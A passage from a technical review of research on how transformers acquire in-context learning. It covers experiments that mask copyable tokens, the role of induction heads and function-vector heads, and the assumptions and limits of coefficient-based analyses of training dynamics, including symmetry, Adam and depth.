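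The fairest comparison uses the translation, grammar and word-meaning tasks, where keeping the answer out of the examples changes almost nothing. Across these 12 tasks, the masked model averages 17.3% and the ordinary model 13.0%. The masked model's small deficit in the first version comes entirely from the three classification tasks, without which it would lead by 20.4% to 18.8%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to produce new answers from examples with much less copying. It also suggests that copying helps a model pick its answer from a small set of labels, which is part of few-shot learning.

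When the answer was kept out, the ability began to improve at about the same time in both models. Function-vector heads still developed in the masked model, and removing them still hurt abstractive tasks more than removing induction heads did. A strong version of the stepping-stone explanation, in which function-vector heads need a sudden rise of strong induction heads first, is therefore unlikely.

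### What the late-token measure was measuring

The same experiment helps explain the token-loss difference, which jumped early in the ordinary model's training, as in 2022. In the masked model, the difference never rose much and then became negative, meaning the model predicted later tokens worse than earlier ones.

Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the difference using only tokens that a model could not predict by copying. The ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump, and the two models did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The jump that had seemed to mark the start of in-context learning therefore mostly reflected the start of copying. Natural text contains so much repetition that copying dominates any average over all its tokens.

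### Controls and repeat runs

Masking removes almost a third of the training signal, which could itself affect the results. In the control model with randomly masked tokens, copying stayed almost intact. After 5,000 steps, its loss on new text was 2.70, close to the ordinary model's 2.67, while the masked model's was 3.76. But the control stopped there, while the other models trained for 19,900 steps, so it cannot show how random masking affects abstractive accuracy at the end of training.

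The masked loss is an average over the remaining tokens, which the model has to predict without copying, so each of them counts about 1.46 times as much as in ordinary training. This extra weight could improve performance on abstractive tasks and hide any harm from having fewer induction heads. The random-masking control does not rule this out, because it gives the extra weight to copyable and other tokens alike.

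Two more pairs of models, trained with different random seeds, gave similar results. In the ordinary models, eight and nine heads scored above 0.8 on prefix matching, compared with one and two in the masked models. When the examples did not contain the answer, accuracy stayed below 3% until step 3,000 in both kinds of model and then rose together. These runs also used different hardware and a different number format from the main run, which makes the agreement more reassuring.

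The researchers also trained two models with 2.8 billion weights on 52.4 billion tokens. The masked model scored 25.2% on the abstractive tasks and the ordinary one 23.0%. With the answer kept out, the scores were 30.3% and 18.4%, and the masked model was better on all 29 tasks with a statistically significant difference. It was still worse at classifying passages in the first version of the test, by 23.2% to 41.2%.

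### How much copying was left

The masked models may still have copied well enough for weak induction heads to help other abilities develop, since a 66% fall leaves about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy on random sequences. But some of the remaining heads were unlikely to be useful for copying. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six attended to the right place but made the right token *less* probable, compared with two in the ordinary model.

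Part of this attention pattern may arise without any reward for copying. Heads that attend to the previous token are useful for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a layer with such heads into an untrained model, the highest prefix-matching score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. That is still a very weak induction head, but it shows how a random head can tend towards the pattern once it can match against the previous token.

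To reduce copying further, the researchers also masked tokens that completed a *similar* bigram, such as one that differs only in a leading space. This removed the loss at 52.5% of tokens and reduced random copying by 89%. Abstractive accuracy now fell too, to 10.9% in the first version of the test, about half the ordinary model's score. With the answer kept out, the stricter model scored 12.8% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Şahin and colleagues emphasize that the stricter model did better on 16 of the 26 tasks with a significant difference, but its average was lower in both versions.

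The results for single tasks suggest that this is more likely due to lost training signal than to abstractive learning needing some copying. Translation improved again under stricter masking, to 7.9%, and accuracy at naming capitals was nearly the same as in the ordinary model. If abstractive tasks in general required copying, both should have got worse. A control with 52.5% of tokens masked at random would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers did not train one.

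The first version of *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) stated that copying is "not essential" for learning abstractive mechanisms. The 2026 revision says only that the link between the two is weaker than researchers had assumed, which fits the evidence better.

### Small models and short training

Many of the abstractive scores are very low. Neither billion-parameter model translated more than 12% of words correctly from any language, and a difference between 4% and 6% is weak evidence about models that translate well. Both models did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were learning something from the prompt.

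The training runs were also short. They used the same settings as Pythia but ended at step 19,900, soon after the step where Yin and Steinhardt first saw function-vector heads in the Pythia models. Those heads kept getting stronger until step 143,000, so the experiment does not show whether a lack of copying would slow that later growth.

Even the larger pair, at 2.8 billion weights, is small by 2026 standards, and GPT-3 was already about 60 times as large in 2020. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter less for few-shot accuracy as models grow, which suggests that the result would hold in larger models. But their largest model had only 7 billion weights, and Kapl and colleagues showed experimentally that a change of architecture can make induction heads matter more again.

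## What the reductions assume and where they can fail

Even for abilities that depend on induction heads, the equations for how the heads form could be wrong about real models. They track a few coefficients and ignore the other weights. Ignoring those weights is justified only if they stay at zero, stay small or make no difference, and the analyses give several kinds of reasons to think this holds.

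### Reasons for dropping the other weights

Exact symmetry is the strictest reason that a few patterns can describe training. Muşat and colleagues derive their 19 coefficients from it, and Musat and colleagues derive their 28. The reduction is exact throughout training, but only when the data has exactly the required symmetry.

Small starting weights give a looser reason to track only a few patterns, because the fastest-growing patterns soon outweigh the rest. Zhang and colleagues derived a single coefficient from this for the merged linear attention layer with isotropic inputs. For separate keys and queries, they had to assume that each head lines up exactly with one principal component. Muşat and colleagues also relied on an assumption to reduce 19 coefficients to three.

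Li, Wang and colleagues assume that the patterns are orthogonal and bound how fast unwanted directions grow. Such bounds can hold despite some randomness in the data, but they don't give exact predictions.

Lavie and colleagues rely on size to fix the values of their two attention coefficients and to justify merging the key and query matrices. If the width is much larger than the sequence length, separate and merged matrices give the same prior distribution over attention patterns.

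Im and colleagues keep only the largest terms at the start of training. This works for ordinary text and doesn't require symmetry, but the guarantee covers only a few steps.

| Analysis | Data | Architecture | Starting weights | Optimizer | Status of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues | Isotropic item-label pairs | Two softmax layers, merged key-query matrices | Zero | Gradient descent, population loss | 19 coefficients proved; three observed, then assumed |
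| Musat and colleagues | Interchangeable token pairs | Softmax layers, fixed value matrices | Inside the subspace | Gradient descent, population loss | Staying inside proved; approach from outside observed |
| Zhang and colleagues, merged | Regression, isotropic inputs | One linear attention layer | Very small | Gradient flow | One coefficient derived |
| Zhang and colleagues, separate | Regression, unequal variances | One linear attention layer | Very small | Gradient flow | Alignment assumed; match with simulations observed |
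| Li, Wang and colleagues | Orthogonal patterns | Softmax layer and ReLU layer | Small, with some matching built in | Gradient descent | Bounds on growth proved |
| Lavie and colleagues | Random tokens to copy | One softmax or linear layer | Not part of the theory | Posterior; Adam and sampling in tests | Form assumed; match with trained models observed |
| Im and colleagues | Ordinary text | Attention-only, several layers | Zero or small random | Gradient descent | First steps proved; later match observed |

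To explain in-context learning in language models, any of these analyses needs four premises:

1. The training data have the symmetry or the separate patterns that the reduction requires.
2. Training stays close to the weights that the coefficients describe.
3. Each coefficient corresponds to a mechanism, or to one step of it.
4. Large language models use that mechanism.

### Two tokens with unequal frequencies

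The strongest objection to the first premise is that real text has almost no exact symmetry. Even two tokens are enough to show the effect. Suppose a model only has to output the token it reads, which is either A, with the vector (1, 0), or B, with the vector (0, 1). Its output matrix starts at zero, and the loss is half the squared error. The matrix stays diagonal, and its two diagonal entries obey

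$$\frac{dc_A}{dt} = p_A(1-c_A), \qquad \frac{dc_B}{dt} = p_B(1-c_B),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the frequencies of the tokens. If both are 0.5, the entries are always equal and the matrix is $cI$, with one coefficient. Swapping A and B then leaves the data unchanged. If the frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1, the swap changes the data and the coefficient splits in two:

| Time | Shared coefficient, equal frequencies | Entry for A at 0.9 | Entry for B at 0.1 |
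|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.393 | 0.593 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.918 | 0.989 | 0.393 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.865 |

Both entries end at 1, so the trained matrix is the identity again. A researcher who examined only the final weights would conclude that one coefficient is enough, although describing how the weights changed during training requires two.

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, study the same kind of model when it predicts the next token from the current one over a full vocabulary. Gradient descent learns what follows each token at a rate proportional to that token's frequency. By Zipf's law, the $k$th most common word in text has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$, so with 30,000 words, the model learns what follows the most common word 30,000 times as fast as what follows the rarest. Kunstner and Bach prove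 that the number of steps needed to reduce the excess loss to a fraction $\epsilon$ of its starting value grows as $d^{1-\epsilon}$, where $d$ is the vocabulary size. For 30,000 words, that is on the order of 170 steps to halve the excess loss and 11,000 to cut it to a tenth.

The symmetry argument can handle such differences, but only by adding coefficients. Musat and colleagues work out the case where pairs have a direction, so that "salt" leads to "pepper" but not the reverse. The two links between tokens (from a token to itself and to its partner) then become at least four. If every token has its own frequency, no swap leaves the data unchanged, and the argument no longer excludes any matrix.

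One reply is to include the frequencies in the pattern, as Im and colleagues do with their bigram statistic. In the two-token example at time 0.1, the entries are 0.086 and 0.010, close to 0.1 times the frequencies. A single coefficient times this uneven pattern therefore describes both entries well until the entry for A starts to level off.

The choice of optimizer can also remove the split. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Kunstner and Bach approximate it with sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. Under sign descent, both entries in the two-token example rise together whatever the token frequencies, so one coefficient is enough again. For text-like frequencies, the number of steps grows only with the square root of the vocabulary size. Random batches weaken this equalizing effect. With one token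 per batch, Adam's average step is roughly proportional to the square root of the token's frequency, so the entry for A would initially rise three times as fast as the entry for B, versus nine times under gradient descent.

### Token vectors that overlap

The timing result of Muşat and colleagues requires all items and labels in a prompt to be orthogonal, so vectors for $N$ pairs need at least $2N$ entries. Very long random vectors are nearly orthogonal. Two with 1,024 entries typically overlap by about 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. But a language model's vocabulary is much larger than the length of its vectors.

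One such overlap is harmless, but the overlaps add up in a matrix that stores many associations. If the matrix stores 30,000 random word pairs with equal strength, the right answer to a query scores about 1, while a wrong answer typically scores about 0.17 above or below zero, and the highest wrong score is about 0.7. The matrix would usually still return the right word, but training on one pair shifts the scores for thousands of others.

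*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) examines how feature overlap affects training in a toy model. When the features did not overlap, the model learned them one after another, at speeds that depended on the data. When the model had to compress them into fewer dimensions, the features mixed and their learning speeds became much more similar. Overlap may therefore make conclusions about the order of learning less reliable, more so than conclusions about the final mechanism. Im and colleagues' word statistics matched Pythia's early representations even though Pythia's word vectors overlap, which is some evidence that overlap does little harm at the very start of training.

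### Invariant does not mean attractive

The second premise requires more than an invariant subspace, because real training starts outside it. The two-weight network with output $ab$ has two invariant lines, $a = b$ and $a = -b$. Subtracting and adding its two equations gives

$$\frac{d(a-b)}{dt} = -(a-b)(1-ab), \qquad \frac{d(a+b)}{dt} = (a+b)(1-ab).$$

As long as $ab$ is below 1, the difference between the weights shrinks and their sum grows, so training moves towards the first line and away from the second. If the weights start at 0.02 and 0.01, they end within 0.00015 of each other. If they start at 3 and 0, they end at about 3.02 and 0.33. Whether training moves towards a reduced description can therefore depend on which subspace the description uses and on how small the starting weights are.

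For the subspace of Musat and colleagues, the evidence for attraction is still only experimental.

### Adam in place of gradient descent

Nearly all the proofs assume gradient descent, but most developers train language models with Adam or a close variant. Gradient descent follows the same path when the coordinates of the weights are rotated. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that Adam's path stays the same when the coordinates are reordered, but not under general rotations. For example, if the gradient is (0.9, 0.1), Adam's first step is along (1, 1), 39 degrees away from the gradient's direction.

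With the population loss, the 19 coefficients in the theory of Muşat and colleagues are still sufficient under Adam. The gradient of a content block has equal entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adam gives equal entries equal steps and does not move entries whose gradient is always zero, so the block remains a multiple of the identity. The position blocks also keep their form, because the nonzero entries of $I$ and $M$ are in different places.

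Adam largely removes the differences in gradient size that produce both the order of learning and the quadratic timing. It would also speed up the 16 coefficients that gradient descent leaves small, so the further reduction to three is less secure. Random batches restore some of the dependence on gradient size, because Adam divides by the size of the whole gradient, including its noise. This may be why Zucchet and colleagues still found a roughly quadratic slowdown in transformers they trained with Adam.

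The argument for the 19 coefficients also requires the patterns to line up with individual weights. Musat and colleagues use token vectors that are orthogonal but can point in any direction, so Adam could push the weights out of their subspace.

A more basic problem is that an equation for the merged key-query matrix alone cannot predict exactly how Adam trains the separate key and query matrices. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Devender Singh (2026) trained copies of a transformer that differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The rotation changed the separate matrices but not their product, so all copies computed the same function at first. They remained equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their key-query products were 56% apart.

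Rescaling has a similar effect. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) compares models in which one matrix is $c$ times larger and its partner $c$ times smaller. The weight pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have the product 1, but if a first Adam step adds 0.01 to each weight, the products become 1.02 and 1.10. Rescaling also affects gradient descent. In the two-weight network, the product changes at a rate proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second.

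Adam may also blur the learning stages that Zhang and colleagues found with separate keys and queries. That result depends on gradient descent learning the strongest directions first, which favours low-rank solutions, which use few directions. Devender Singh tested nine optimizers for this preference by having each reconstruct a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from incomplete measurements. The four whose behaviour doesn't change when the coordinates are rotated, including gradient descent, had relative errors of at most 0.313. Adam's error was between 0.56 and 0.58 at every step size that fitted the measurements. Gradually replacing Adam's separate scaling of each weight with one shared scale lowered the error to 0.20.

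The two-coefficient theory of Lavie and colleagues did closely match models trained with Adam. But it predicts where training ends, and the greater concern is how Adam affects the path training takes to get there.

### Training one layer at a time

Some proofs assume the layers are trained one at a time, which avoids the interaction between them. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, show that the order of training can determine whether the model learns at all. Their model has one softmax attention head and a linear output layer, and it has to output +1 if a sequence of any length contains a particular symbol and −1 if it does not.

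With even attention, a symbol that occurs once among 25 makes up 1/25 of the average. The model subtracts a fixed 1 from its output, so that symbol's output weight would have to be 50 to give the answer +1. In a sequence of two symbols, the same weight would give an output of 24. The output layer therefore cannot solve the task alone. Attention cannot solve it alone either, because output weights fixed in advance cannot suit every possible target symbol.

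Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that one gradient step on attention followed by full training of the output layer also fails for at least one target. Learning succeeds with one step on the output layer, then one on attention, then further training of the output layer. When both layers were trained together, the output weights separated before the attention weights did. These results support proofs that begin with the output layer, such as the three-step construction of Bietti and colleagues. They are also evidence against assuming that the attention-first order, which works for simpler networks, works for transformers.

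### Finite data, feed-forward layers and depth

Using the population loss also removes sampling error. The average gradient over a finite set of prompts violates the symmetry slightly, and the violation shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of prompts. These violations largely cancel when every step uses a new batch, but a fixed training set pushes the weights in the same wrong directions every time, which lets the model memorize individual prompts. Even so, for any fixed error tolerance, the three-phase training of Han and Ghoshdastidar works with a finite sample of on the order of $d \ln d$ examples for $d$ symbols, or about 7,000 for 1,000 symbols, ignoring constants.

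Feed-forward layers are harder to include because their nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Swapping two tokens is not a problem if each token has its own neuron, since the swap only exchanges neurons. But rotating a position vector mixes neurons, so the extension by Musat and colleagues fails for ReLU. They also only sketch the proof for trainable value matrices.

Depth weakens the claim that the description is small. For pairs of tokens and one head per layer, the subspace of Musat and colleagues has

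$$4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^L + 2^{L+1}$$

dimensions for $L$ layers. This gives 28 for two layers and 1,428 for five, but about 22 million for 12. Extra heads increase the number too: two layers with eight heads each already need 2,786. The reason is that each layer can read any combination of what earlier heads wrote. Most of these coefficients may never grow, as in the two-layer experiments, but the symmetry proof does not identify the few that will.

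### Whether a coefficient names a mechanism

In the three-coefficient model of Muşat and colleagues, attention on the right label approaches 100% as the coefficients grow. Singh and colleagues (2025) found that in their own model, the heads' attention on the right label levelled off at around 80% on average. The combined effect of the heads also differed from the sum of their individual effects, which they take as preliminary evidence that several heads work together on overlapping signals. If so, the strength of a pattern in one head may be a poor measure of that head's contribution.

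*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports that in softmax models trained on regression prompts, the heads split into two groups with opposite signs. Together they approximate a corrected gradient step on the examples, which one would not guess from studying a single head. But the paper also supports the reductions, because these patterns appear early, persist throughout training and extend to inputs that are not isotropic.

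The best reply comes from Musat and colleagues' deletion experiments, in which the three induction-head coefficients were together sufficient for in-context learning and each was necessary. This evidence favours treating a coefficient as one step of a mechanism and testing the steps together. That conclusion is secure only in small models, where researchers can delete everything else.

### Whether large models use the same mechanism

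The fourth premise is the weakest. In the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, and none of the reductions here includes a coefficient for these heads. The equations can be defended as an explanation of copying and pattern continuation, which do depend on induction heads in models of up to 20 billion weights, but not of few-shot learning in general.

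### Why researchers accept these costs

Researchers use these reductions mainly because they give equations that can be solved, or at least simulated with little compute. Musat and colleagues argue that restricting training to a few coefficients makes it practical to run many experiments and generate hypotheses before testing them at scale. They also hope that predicting when skills appear will reduce safety risks. Kunstner and Bach acknowledge that one can fit a table of word pairs directly, without gradient descent. They use this model because it is simple enough to solve and still reproduces gradient descent's poor performance on text-like data.

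A second reason concerns when copying appears during training. Lavie and colleagues suggest that their formula for the amount of data needed could be the basis for scaling laws that predict this. So far, such predictions have worked better on the tasks they came from than on text, as the effect of context length showed.

The third reason is that researchers can delete or freeze a named coefficient, or train it alone. This benefit has held up best. A deletion experiment can show that three coefficients produce an ability even if the theory is wrong about how quickly they grew.

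### Explanations without training coefficients

Other researchers explain in-context learning by asking what a good predictor should do. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, build on the proposal by Xie and colleagues (2021) that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. On this view, the model treats the prompt as evidence about which task it faces:

$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{next}\mid\text{task},\text{prompt})\,P(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt}).$$

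Deora and colleagues trained transformers on random Markov chains in which the next symbol depended on either one or three previous symbols. The transformers used counts of what followed the last symbol for the simpler chains, and counts of what followed the last three symbols for the others. They could have used three-symbol counts for every prompt, because a table for three previous symbols can also represent the simpler chains.

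Bayesian inference explains this preference. Suppose B followed A in eight of ten cases, made up of four of the five where A came after one symbol and four of the five where it came after another. A simple hypothesis has one unknown probability that B follows A, while a more complex one has a separate probability for each preceding symbol. If all values of the unknown probabilities are equally likely in advance, the data have a probability of 1/495 under the simple hypothesis and 1/900 under the complex one, so the simple hypothesis is favoured by a factor of 1.8. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the factor is about 5.

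The researchers also gave GPT-4 examples consistent with both of two rules, copying the first bit or taking the majority of three other bits. GPT-4 consistently copied the first bit, which is the simpler rule. This extends the account to a large commercial model, but the test cannot distinguish a penalty for complexity from greater familiarity with copying.

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that if each text comes from one of several sources, its earlier tokens help identify the source, so any accurate predictor, whatever its architecture, must get better as the text goes on. This explains why in-context learning is useful but not whether a particular network will acquire it, and the recurrent networks of Chan and colleagues never did.

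The Bayesian account and the coefficient analyses are compatible, because the first specifies what to predict and the second describe how training builds the mechanism that computes that prediction. For random Markov chains, the Bayesian prediction uses transition counts, which an induction head can compute.

*Learning without training* gives another description, in which each token of context acts like a small temporary update to the model's weights. The updates resemble gradient descent with a different loss for every token. One can write almost any series of changes in this form, so we learn little from the form alone, and the paper itself treats the particular structure of the updates as the informative part.

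Researchers can follow training without choosing patterns in advance by measuring the geometry of the loss landscape. These measurements estimate how much room the weights have to move while the loss stays below a threshold. If the loss near a solution is $x^2$, keeping it below 0.0001 allows $x$ to move by 0.01, while a loss of $x^4$ allows 0.1. The local learning coefficient measures how quickly this room shrinks as the threshold is lowered, and researchers estimate it by sampling weights near a trained model. A change in the coefficient can reveal that a model has reorganized even when the loss is not changing. Estimating it does not require symmetric data or a merged key-query matrix, but the result is a single number for the whole model or one of its parts, so researchers need other experiments to find out which mechanism changed.
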